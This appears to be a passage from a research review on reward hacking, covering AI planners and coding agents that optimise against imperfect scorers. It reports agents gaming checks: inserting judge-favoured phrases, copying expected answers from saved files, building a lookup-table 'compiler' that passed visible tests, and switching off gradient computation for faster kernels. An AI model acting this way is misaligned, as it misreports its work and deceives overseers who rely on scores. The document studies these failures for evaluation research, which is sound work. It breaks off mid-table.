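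The planner might also have been exploiting the simulator instead of the rules. Liu and colleagues tested this by showing the planner model 441 pairs of plans, each in both orders, and asking which plan the simulator would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, close to chance, and tended to pick whichever plan came first. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the strategies target the rules, but it is only partial evidence because a planner can exploit a scorer without being able to predict it. As Wahi points out, keeping the outputs that score well can be enough to make a scorer's mistakes more common.

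### Writing in the judge's vocabulary

In one commercial example, a prompt revision raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without improving precision at finding defects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running systems that improve their own prompts, mostly for reviewing contracts. In the compliance tasks, one model read a contract clause, checked whether it broke a policy, quoted the offending words and explained the problem. A language-model judge compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. Another model, the optimiser, rewrote the reviewing model's prompt to raise the scores.

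The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed passage full of the standard terms the judge favoured. Wahi says nothing in the history of earlier prompt changes had pointed the optimiser towards these terms.

But the judge's verdicts may have done so. In the system Wahi describes, one model studies the failed cases together with their verdicts and passes a diagnosis to the optimiser. If the judge faulted an explanation for lacking the expected phrase, the obvious response would be to add it. That would still be unprompted, in that nobody disclosed the flaw, but it is much easier than working out the flaw from a score alone.

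Some of the new passes may have been deserved. Wahi describes another case in which the same kind of judge failed a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. If many of the original explanations were correct but unconventionally worded, the added vocabulary would have made the score more accurate. The rise would still count as gaming, because the explanations got no better, but 80.0% wouldn't necessarily be an overestimate.

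The percentages are a little puzzling because no single set of fewer than 65 cases can produce both 23.1% and 80.0%, and the compliance test sets had between 9 and 19 cases each. Wahi may have pooled several sets, or the number of explanations under review may have changed between the two measurements. The figures also come from single runs on one model family, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the system is internal. The case shows that this kind of gaming can happen in ordinary use, but it doesn't show how often it happens.

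Wahi's team found an even cruder example in an early prototype, in which a model rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, to bring its ratings closer to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the scoring program silently filled in a 3 every time. Because the reference scores clustered nearer to 3 than the judge's own ratings had, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt. The search seems to have found this loophole by chance rather than through any insight.

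Other models exploited loopholes deliberately. Some of Wahi's contract-review agents could read files and found the expected answers in saved results from earlier tests. One agent's reasoning included a plan to output the expected text exactly. On 47 cases, these agents' runs scored 100%, but the score fell to 68.1% after Wahi's team removed the files and the tools for reading them.

### How much the planners had to work out

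In the business plans, the rule systems and the contract reviews, the planner had to raise a score without being told where the scorer was weak. In all three, at least some of the higher scores came from that weakness. A language model can evidently end up using a loophole without being told about it or instructed to look for one.

Most of the loopholes the planners found were close to things they would have written anyway. Cutting a step is a normal way to edit a plan, and using the expected terminology is a normal way to write a compliance report. In the best-of-N results, the untrained model found slightly more than half of the historical loopholes in 60 plans. A loophole that appears in about 1.1% of a model's plans has an even chance of turning up among 60, so many of these loopholes were probably at least that common in the model's output.

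Sampling is much less useful for finding a loophole that a model almost never tries, such as the checklist edit that GPT-4o-mini never made in 10,000 attempts. Feedback and reflection made that edit achievable. The business-plan model also received feedback, but its loophole was so easy to hit at random that the experiment can't show whether the feedback helped.

Models also don't reliably find loopholes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports five training runs against a language-model judge, each with a different random seed. In three runs, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points while the answers became no more accurate. The other two showed no such inflation. The business-plan model failed to find a higher-scoring gamed version for five plans, and even the trained planner missed almost 39% of the historical loopholes.

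These results can't be combined into a general rate of discovery, because the 21 of 26 is a share of plans, the 61.25% is a share of known loopholes, and Wahi reported the contract case because it went wrong. Someone with a new scorer could get a more useful estimate by sampling about 60 plans from an untrained model and reading the highest-scoring ones. If a loophole already appears in those plans, the planner is likely to find it without any help.

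## When does harder search against an imperfect scorer make plans worse?

If a loophole turns up among 60 sampled plans, it will turn up more often among 1,000. The larger sample will also include better plans that don't exploit it, so the top-scoring plan could be better or worse, depending on the errors the scorer makes. Random errors are the simplest to analyse.

### Random error

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated.

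*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) works through an example in which three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, all of it error. With ten options, the average is 1.54.

The general proof compares the chosen option, A, with the truly best option, B. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most B's, so A's error (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as B's. Nobody picked B for its estimate, so B's error averages zero. A's error therefore averages zero or more.

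The overstatement shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the best option then often has the highest estimate. If three options are one standard deviation apart, the choice is right 73% of the time and the winning estimate is too high by 0.54 on average. (The original article gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction attributes to a mistake in their simulation.) Errors that all the options share also do less harm. If the estimates for several versions of a research project use the same chance of technical success, a mistake in that figure shifts all the estimates in the same direction and favours none of them much.

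A plan can be good even when its score is inflated. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, describes the problem as an over-optimistic estimate rather than a bad decision. Suppose quality and error are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is their sum. A plan's expected quality is then half its score. The highest-scoring of 100 plans scores about 3.5 on average and is worth about 1.8. Anyone who expected 3.5 will be disappointed, but the plan is still far better than one picked at random, which is worth 0 on average.

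Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as noisy and combining it with one's prior expectation. Here that means halving every score, which corrects the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking would change if the scorer were less reliable for some plans than for others. Ben-Haim objects that the correction needs probability distributions for quality and error, and it's unclear where a decision-maker would get them.

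Random error can do harm when a planner revises an existing plan, because the chosen revision must then be compared with the original rather than with a random candidate. If most edits damage a good plan, the original might be worth 2 more than the average revision. The best-scoring of 100 revisions is worth only 1.8 more than the average revision, so the founder ends up slightly worse off even though the scorer has no loophole to exploit.

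### Adding a loophole

Now suppose that 1 plan in 1,000 has a loophole that earns it a score of 10, although the plan is worth −5. Ordinary plans almost never score 10, so the planner picks a loophole plan whenever it draws one.

| Plans drawn | Chance of drawing a loophole plan | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value of the winner | True value if there were no loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
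| 10 | 1.0% | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 8.0 | −2.3 | 2.3 |

The highest-scoring plan's expected true value peaks at about 1.3, with roughly 40 draws. From about 350 draws on, that plan is worse on average than a random one. Its expected score rises throughout, so someone watching only the score would see no reason to stop.

An ordinary test of the scorer probably wouldn't reveal the problem either. Given two random plans, this scorer ranks the better one higher about 75% of the time. The loophole hardly affects that figure, because only 1 pair in 500 includes a loophole plan.

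The damage depends on what the loophole plan is worth. If it were worth 0 instead of −5, the winner's expected value would still fall from 1.6 at 100 draws to 0.8 at 1,000, but it would never fall below a random plan's.

True quality can follow other paths too. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. A common loophole with a moderate score can produce decline followed by recovery. Suppose 1 plan in 10 scores 3 and is worth −5. A random plan is then worth −0.5, and the highest-scoring of 10 is worth about −2.3, because a loophole plan usually gets the top score. The highest-scoring of 1,000 is worth about +2.3, because some honest plan has scored well above 3.

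### Kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that optimising a measure can break its link with the goal. One is the regressional effect of random error, mentioned earlier. They say this effect is unavoidable because any inexact measure diverges from the goal at the top of its range.

The extremal effect, where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal fails in extreme cases, can arise in two ways. The measure may be a simplification that works only in the ordinary range, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve. Or the world may work differently at the extremes. For example, wind speed changes with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned near the ground fails higher up.

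A causal effect arises when someone changes the measure without changing what it measures. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters students' grades. Similarly, deleting regulatory approval from the text of a business plan doesn't change the company's actual position. Producing this kind of effect takes little search, which may be why the business-plan model usually produced it in one or two revisions.

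An adversarial effect needs a second party with its own goals. In a story about colonial India, the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them to collect it. A language model could in principle exploit a scorer in this way, but the business-plan results can be explained without assuming that it has such a goal.

The best-known early measurement of these effects is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI. In 2022 they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised a language model's answers against the small models, the large model's score for those answers first rose and then fell.

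For best of N, the curve fitted the formula

true gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the scorer and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's ordinary output. (Precisely, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) For best of N, d² is about ln N − (N − 1)/N, so d grows very slowly. It is about 1.2 for 10 draws, 1.9 for 100 and 2.4 for 1,000. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. If quality peaked at 10 draws, for example, the whole gain would be gone by about 740.

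Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data made the scorer more robust. A language model five times the size gained less from optimisation, but its answers were best at almost the same distance.

If a scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed, expected quality always rises with the score, so such errors can't make quality decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal effects. Their experiments used GPT-3 models, and they warn that their curves may no longer hold once models can actively manipulate a scorer.

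### What the theorems assume

Skalse and colleagues' theorem, mentioned earlier, rules out nearly every imperfect scorer once the planner may mix its options at random. Suppose the score and the true value both run from 0 for the worst plan to 1 for the best, and a third plan is worth 0.4 but scores 0.7. A lottery that follows the best plan 55% of the time and the worst plan 45% of the time scores 0.55 and is worth 0.55. It is better than the third plan, but the scorer ranks it lower. The same construction works whenever a plan's score and value differ on this scale, so only a scorer that matches every plan's true value avoids this problem.

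Skalse and colleagues also show that considering only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic behaviour doesn't help. For a finite set of options, however, there is always at least one useful scorer that differs from the owner's ranking and is still safe. This result applies to a planner that picks from a list of written plans, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular scorer is safe.

The theorem is of little help in predicting what an actual planner will do, partly because it counts a scorer as hackable even if its only mistake is giving a low score to excellent behaviour. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a search for high scores would be unlikely to find that behaviour. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change by accident. Laidlaw and colleagues call the definition "clearly too restrictive".

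A second group of theorems concerns the size of the scorer's largest errors. An error is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution (technically, their probability falls more slowly than any exponential). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a planner that accepts only plans above a threshold score, with quality and error independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently thinner tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected quality of accepted plans back to the average for all plans, because nearly every very high score comes from a very large error. If the error has a thin enough tail and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of accepted plans rises without limit as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves a stronger result.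 When errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality's, score and quality are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring plans.

In all these cases the error is independent of quality, so the winner is never worse on average than a random candidate, whatever the shape of the error. Raising a plan's quality while keeping its error the same raises its score, so its chance of winning can't go down. Better plans are therefore at least as likely to win as worse ones. Search can do worse than random choice only if the plans the scorer overrates are disproportionately bad. This is true of the loophole in the table, where the one plan in 1,000 with a huge positive error is also terrible.

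The errors of real scorers seem to depend on the quality of what they score. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two openly available reward models looked roughly normally distributed, with no clear sign of heavy tails. With tails like these, harder search should have kept improving the answers if error were independent of quality, but Gao and colleagues had measured a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are related, although Gao and colleagues used different reward models, from OpenAI, which may have had heavier tails.

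It also isn't enough for a scorer to be right on average at every level of quality. In another of their examples, plan quality is normally distributed, and the scorer is exact for very good and very bad plans but makes large random errors on plans within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then go to middling plans that the scorer happens to overrate, and no amount of search reliably finds the best plans.

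### Why the method of search matters

Wahi compares training, selection and prompt revision in a small calculation with five possible outputs and two faulty scorers. Before any optimisation, half of what the model produces is output *a*, which is worthless. Output *c* is the best, worth 0.9, and appears 16% of the time. Output *e* is worth 0.1 and appears 0.5% of the time. The average true value at that point is 0.31.

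The first scorer gives its highest score to *e*, the rare bad output. Best of N improves the result up to 8 draws, where the true value is 0.68. The true value falls to about 0.29 by 100 draws and approaches 0.1 with thousands, because the draws then almost always include *e*, which is selected. With a mathematical stand-in for training, the true value also rises, to a peak of 0.67, and then falls to 0.40. The stand-in for prompt revision ends at 0.60. It can shift the outputs in only one direction and by a limited amount, so it never concentrates on *e*.

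The second scorer wrongly gives the highest score to *a*, the common worthless output, so selection goes wrong from the start. Best of 10 returns *a* 99.9% of the time, and the training stand-in also gets steadily worse. Prompt revision is no longer protected by its limited reach, and its true value falls to 0.04.

Wahi calculated these results exactly from made-up numbers and ran no language models, so they don't show which method is safer in practice. But they explain why no one ranking of the methods could hold in every case. Selection can pick out one rare plan, while revising a prompt changes many outputs at once, so a scorer tested against one method may fail against another.

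### How far a planner can trust its scorer

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, worked out how much true improvement a planner can guarantee, then tested the result on simulated robots. Their planner is a robot controller, not a language model. At each step, it takes the next 20 actions from a cloned policy, a program trained to imitate recorded behaviour, and makes 256 noisy variants of that sequence. It simulates and scores each variant, then averages them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. It carries out the first action of that average and repeats the process.

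A setting called the temperature controls how hard the method searches, and lower temperatures mean harder search. At a high temperature all the variants count almost equally, while near zero only the top-scoring one counts, which is the same as picking the best of 256.

The mathematics applies to any finite set of candidates. Give each of N plans a weight w, with the weights averaging 1. If every weight is 1, there is no search. The apparent gain is how much the weighting raises the average score, and the true gain is how much it raises the average true value, measured in the same units. Bakshi and Bose prove that

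|apparent gain − true gain| ≤ σ × s.

Here σ, the error spread, is the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the N plans, so an error that all the plans share doesn't affect it. The distance moved, s, is the square root of the average of (w − 1)². If the weight falls equally on the best k of N plans, s = √(N/k − 1).

The difference between the two gains is the average of (w − 1) multiplied by each plan's error, measured from the average error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average can't exceed σ × s. It equals σ × s when the scorer overrates each plan in proportion to the extra weight the plan gets, so no smaller bound can hold in general.

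Suppose the scores of 256 plans have a standard deviation of 1 and the error spread is 0.6. Spreading the weight over the top half gives an apparent gain of about 0.8 and a distance of 1, so the true gain is at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Putting all the weight on the top plan raises the apparent gain to about 2.8, but it also raises the distance to about 16, so the true gain could be as low as −6.8. This worst case occurs if the scorer overrates the top plan by 9.6 and makes no other errors, as with a loophole. The error spread is still only 0.6 because the error affects just 1 plan in 256.

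**When no gain can be guaranteed.** By the same inequality, the apparent gain can't exceed the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by s. If the error spread is at least as large as that standard deviation, the scorer's mistakes could account for all the differences between the scores, and the possible loss cancels any apparent gain. Search may still help, but the planner can't guarantee an improvement without knowing more about the error.

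**When to stop.** Each further unit of distance adds less apparent gain than the last, because the planner has already moved its weight towards the best-scoring plans, but it still adds σ to the possible loss. The guaranteed gain therefore peaks where the next unit adds exactly σ to the apparent gain. Bakshi and Bose weight each plan in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cut-off. Under this rule, the apparent gain from each extra unit of distance equals the temperature multiplied by s. The controller lowers the temperature until this product falls to σ, then stops. It can calculate the product from its own weights, but someone has to estimate σ.

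Best of N has no such stopping point. As N grows, the possible loss grows like √N, while the top score among normally distributed scores grows much more slowly, so the guarantee gets worse. The scores don't show this. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), which studies the same selection method, the winner of N draws outscores a random candidate N/(N + 1) of the time, or 99% for 100 draws, even when its true quality falls well short.

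### What happened to the robots

The scorers were small neural networks trained on pairs of recorded clips, each pair labelled with which clip was better. Some labels came from crowd workers and some from the two authors, who judged the clips without knowing their true return, which is the simulator's own measure of success on each task. A program produced other, synthetic labels by ranking clips by true return, with occasional mistakes. The controller planned in the same simulator that ran the robot, so its predictions of the robot's movements were exact. The table gives the true return.

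| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopping robot, crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer, 2,000 synthetic labels | 898 | 899 | 948 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 |
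| Sliding a plate, 2,000 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 977 | 319 |

The comparison is clearest for the running robot. Harder search reduced its true return from 480 to 262 with a scorer trained on crowd labels, but raised it from 884 to 980 with a perfect scorer. The hopping robot did worse under harder search even with a perfect scorer, because it often fell over beyond the 20 steps that the controller looked ahead. The learned scorer therefore caused only part of the hopping robot's decline.

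Harder search didn't always make plans worse. With 2,000 labels instead of 500, hard search beat the cloned policy on the drawer task, though more labels didn't help on the plate task. On a window-opening task, hard search raised the return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392, regardless of the number of labels.

The drawer task with human labels was the worst case. The cloned policy opened the drawer every time, but under hard search the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, with the arm pulling about 10 cm short of the handle. This happened even though the labeller's stated preferences matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time.

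The trouble seems to have come from the 55 of 300 pairs that the labeller couldn't tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they used only the 245 decided pairs, also in true order, it never opened the drawer. Dropping 55 random pairs instead still gave 6 of 10, so the missing close comparisons mattered more than the smaller number of labels. A planner chooses between slight variations of one plan, so labels for only the obvious cases don't help it much.

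This also explains why the usual test did not reveal the problem. One drawer scorer correctly ranked 88% of the recorded pairs held out of its training, but its scores on the planner's own 256 proposals had a correlation of just 0.07 with true return. The hopping robot's scorer showed the reverse, with a correlation of 0.08 on individual steps of the recorded data and 0.66 on the proposals. In 11 of 13 settings, the correlation on the proposals predicted to within 6% how much the first bit of search would help or hurt.

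Bakshi and Bose see two failures in the results. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the scorer's estimate of what the robot actually did rose as the true return fell, which suggests that the planner had found states the scorer overrated. On the plate task, and with human labels, that estimate fell too. They attribute this to a repeated optimizer's curse, in which the controller keeps choosing a plan that looks good by luck, takes one step, and chooses again. The noisy variants were usually worse than the cloned policy's own plan, so selection had to make up that loss before it could improve anything. This interpretation fits the numbers, but they haven't proved it.

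To estimate the error spread, Bakshi and Bose ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals by true return and checked how often the scorer's ranking matched. With the stopping rule set this way, the robot succeeded in all 50 runs on both the drawer and the plate with 500 labels, and kept 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return. On the drawer with human labels, the rule allowed no search. It also restricted search too much on the window, where harder search would have helped.

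A real robot would need a person to rank the pairs, and the results can depend on who does it. When the author whose labels had trained the drawer scorer also ranked the 100 pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it opened in all 10. The original labeller can't detect mistakes they share with the scorer. Comparing several scorers trained on the same labels has a similar weakness, and their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

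Labeling the planner's own attempts also helped. Bakshi and Bose kept the total at 500 labels for the drawer task but used half of them on these attempts, and hard search then scored 834 instead of 504. When they also used a cautious average of five scorers, hard search scored 975 and opened the drawer every time.

The tasks are simulated, the scorers are small, most results come from ten runs, and only two people provided the human labels. The returns don't measure how often a language model's plans would go wrong. The bound still applies to those plans, as long as the score and true value share a scale. Someone who picks the best of 60 written plans has moved a distance of √59, or about 7.7, so the score gain could overstate the true gain by nearly eight times the error spread.

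### Is gaming inevitable?

The theory shows that nearly every imperfect scorer misranks something, and that the top score tends to be an overestimate. Neither result means that harder search must make plans worse. Search against a faulty scorer helped on the window-opening task, and in the normal example it helps at every N.

Harder search can make plans worse when the scorer's errors favour bad plans, and the winner may then be worse than a plan picked at random. Random errors mostly make the score a less accurate forecast of how well the winner will do. The search also has to find plans that exploit the flaw. If only 1 plan in 1,000 does, the flaw hardly matters to someone who draws 10, unless feedback or training makes such plans more common.

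The scorer's accuracy matters most on the plans that the search favours, which may be very different from the ones used to test it. The business-plan formula could rank complete plans perfectly and still rank the model's revisions poorly, many of which deleted or merged steps.

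## How often do language models' score gains fail on independent measures?

Measuring how accurate a scorer is on the plans a search favours requires a held-out measure of those plans. This is fairly easy to get for software, because most programs run quickly and whoever writes one set of tests can write a second set and hide it from the planner. Most measurements so far therefore come from language models writing code.

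Plans are much harder to check against an independent measure. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. Carrying out the plans would have been the ideal test but was impractical, so the researchers asked experts to compare them. The comparison took 225 hours for 100 research goals and was done only once, at the end of the project. Even when a business or policy plan is carried out, the outcome shows only how that version did, not how an alternative would have done.

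### Visible and hidden tests in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set 30 programming tasks for coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. The smallest task was a parser for a common data format, which takes about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest was an operating-system kernel, which takes about 110,000.

Each task came with a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each checking one feature. The agent could run these tests any number of times. An average of 93 hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, separate visible tests checked whether the program could join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test might require all three in one query. The specification also required these combinations, and a reference program passed both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues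 measured the gap as the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of hidden tests passed.

In about 2,000 runs, the agents usually passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap averaged 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method.

The gap tended to be larger for longer programs. At the 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeds, it grew by about 27 points (the abstract gives 28) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. But length alone is a poor predictor of the gap for a particular program (R² = 0.21).

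Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, though even the strongest had a gap. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Weak and strong models did about equally well on the visible tests, but the strong models did better on the hidden tests.

More search did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero at every step, and for Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and Claude Code it rose late in the search. The gap in the worst runs often grew too. This fits the theory, in which further search can help or hurt depending on the scorer's errors. No search method was best for every agent.

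### The compiler that was a lookup table

One task was to write a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Codex used a compiler already installed on the machine to get the correct output for every visible test, then stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored output. Earlier in the same run, the search program, AIDE, had produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, but AIDE kept the lookup table because it passed more visible tests.

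| Compiler | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler, discarded | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Lookup table, kept | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Claude's C Compiler, built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. When Zhao and colleagues inspected programs by hand, they found far more cases of features that worked alone but failed together. One database passed every visible test and only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. (That task had just 11 hidden tests, so each one counts for about nine points.)

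Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, because a correct program would pass both sets. But a program with ordinary bugs can have a gap without any gaming. Suppose each feature works in 95% of uses, independently of the others. The program will pass about 95% of the single-feature tests but only 0.95^5, or 77%, of tests that combine five features, a gap of 18 points. Larger programs have more features to combine, so this could also explain part of the link between gap and length.

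Claude's C Compiler, in the last row of the table, gives a rough idea of how large the gap can be without gaming. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under continuous human supervision, and its developers tested it on a different and much larger set of programs. It was never optimised against SpecBench's visible tests, so its gap of 14.5 points can't come from gaming them. Most of the gap came from invalid C programs that the compiler wrongly accepted, and its developers' tests contained only valid ones.

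On the same task, the agents working alone with AIDE had a median gap of 55 points. The comparison is imperfect because the supervised compiler is more than 20 times as long as the genuine one that AIDE discarded. But it suggests that ordinary gaps in testing explain only part of the 55-point difference.

### Faster kernels that don't speed up training

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier workshop study by the same four researchers, looked at improvements instead of final pass rates. Agents had 100 steps to improve a piece of code. A result counted as reward hacking if the visible score improved but the real score didn't.

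The study used 43 KernelBench tasks about GPU kernels, which are small programs that each do one kind of calculation on a graphics chip. The visible score was how much faster the new kernel ran by itself, and the real score was whether a whole AI model trained faster with it. The study also used ten difficult scheduling and packing problems from ALE-Bench. For these, the agent saw its score on a few test cases, and the real score came from the full set.

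By this measure, 73.8% of the KernelBench results and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench results were reward hacking. These averages include runs in which the agent reviewed its own work for signs of gaming. Without that review, the figures were 78.5% and 44.1%.

Some of these gains were clearly not real improvements. The study's examples of exploits include switching off the calculation of gradients, which a model needs in order to learn, and writing code that works only for a narrow range of input sizes. Other gains may have been real but too small to noticeably affect training time. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 1% faster, and ordinary variation in timing could hide that. The study would then count a real improvement to the kernel as reward hacking. On ALE-Bench, an agent could also get a better score on the visible cases partly by luck.

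According to the abstract, reward hacking on KernelBench rose from 26.4% at 10 steps to 57.8% at 100. The results section instead describes these figures as the percentage of tasks with a visible gain minus the percentage with a real gain. Tasks with only a real gain reduce that difference, so at least 57.8% of tasks had a visible gain and no real one at 100 steps.

### Do stronger models game more?

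Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, found that stronger models gamed more, the opposite of SpecBench's pattern. They built AgentPressureBench from 34 machine-learning competitions, such as predicting who survived the Titanic. An agent had to train a model and improve its score on a public set of examples, but the correct answers to that set were in the agent's folder. A simulated user kept demanding a higher score for up to 30 rounds. A private set, which the agent never saw, measured whether the trained model had really improved.

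Thirteen agents each did every task three times, for 1,326 runs in total. In 403 of these, or 30%, a language-model judge found at least one round in which the agent had used the public answers as a shortcut. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but its rates for each model family fit 403 better.) In these runs, the agents mostly copied the answers or trained their models on them. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 92% of sampled rounds, and the judge missed exploits more often than it flagged exploits that hadn't happened.

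The agents that did better on the private sets also tended to exploit more. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30. GPT-5.4 exploited in 97% of its runs, while the three Llama models and DeepSeek R1 together did so in about 15 of their 408 runs.

The two studies conflict partly because they count different things. SpecBench measures the gap between a program's scores on visible and hidden tests. Nearly every model had a visible score close to 100%, so the gap is roughly the percentage of hidden tests that the program failed, and a stronger model that writes better programs will have a smaller gap almost automatically. Chen and colleagues count runs in which the agent used the answers, even if it also did good work. In one run that they count as an exploit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the answers for a Russian text task and scored 100% on the public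 set and 97% on the private set, a gap of only three points.

Even within one experiment, the definition can change which model looks worse. On KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.5 gamed 84.0% of the tasks and GPT-5.1-Codex gamed 70.5%, but the average difference between visible and real improvement was larger for GPT-5.1-Codex (0.96 against 0.70). The uncertainty on that second comparison is about as large as the difference between the two models, so it is weak evidence.

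But definitions don't explain everything. In AgentPressureBench, the GPT models used exploits most often and also had a large gap between public and private scores. On a task about locating Japanese characters, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on the public set and 0% on the private one. A capable model can therefore look bad by either measure if the shortcut is easy enough. Copying answers from a file takes a few lines of code, whereas Codex had to build a system for its lookup table.

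The instructions also differed. In a smaller experiment with 12 runs per setting, making the user's messages insistent instead of mild moved the first exploit from about round 20 to round 4 on average. Explicitly banning the use of the answers cut the number of runs with an exploit from 12 to 1.

Both findings could easily be true. Stronger models build better programs when they have to, and they may also be quicker to use a shortcut when one is available. But Chen and colleagues' correlation rests on only 13 models from four families, so it could partly reflect how particular companies train their models. Scoring the same runs by both measures would be a better test.

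### Agents that came to game less

Optimising for a score can also reduce gaming. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent repeatedly rewrite the code that controls how a second agent searches and what it remembers. The second agent's underlying language model stayed the same. After each rewrite, the second agent worked on a set of tasks, guided by visible scores. The system then graded it on private data it never saw and kept the rewrite only if this grade went up. Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

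The researchers then tested three versions of the agent on GPU kernels, which had played no part in the selection. Each of the 38 tests paired a kernel with a model to train with it. The original agent gamed 55% of the tests, an intermediate version 39% and the final one 32%. An agent the company's engineers had developed over two years gamed 39%.

These percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 combinations. The fall from 21 to 12 would be fairly unlikely to happen by chance if the combinations were independent, but several probably share a kernel. The final agent and the human-built one differ by only three combinations, too few to show that either games less. All the tested versions also came from a single series of rewrites.

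Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrite reduced the gaming. The final agent's instructions included a reminder that a private test would decide the score and that the agent should prefer solutions that generalise. Another rewrite repaired a scoring script that had crashed on every test case whenever one failed. The researchers point out that the agent fixed this flaw instead of exploiting it, though the repair would also tend to raise the agent's grade.

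The paper says the process never explicitly optimised for the reduction, but there was an indirect incentive. An agent that overfits the visible scores gets a worse private grade, so choosing agents by that grade favours those whose gains hold up. The gains also carried over to four other benchmarks, where the final agent matched or beat the human-built one.

The results from SpecBench, the kernel study and the self-improving agents all come from Weco AI, a company that develops research agents. That doesn't make them wrong, and the first two don't make its products look good, but it would help if another group replicated the kernel results.

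### Research plans written for a rubric

The research-plan experiment by Goel and colleagues is the closest of these studies to the business-plan case, because its planner wrote ordinary plans in prose. The researchers took research goals from published papers and had a language model write a ten-item rubric for each. They then used reinforcement learning to train another model, Qwen3-30B, to write plans. A frozen copy of Qwen3-30B from before this training graded each plan, and the reward was the share of rubric items that the plan satisfied without breaking any of seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws.

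In early trials, the plans got much longer. A longer plan can cover more rubric items, and language-model judges tend to prefer long answers anyway. Goel and colleagues therefore penalised any plan over 750 words.

For the final test, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models without carrying them out. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and its plans received an average rating of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. The table shows how often they preferred the trained model's plan on each criterion.

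| Criterion | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
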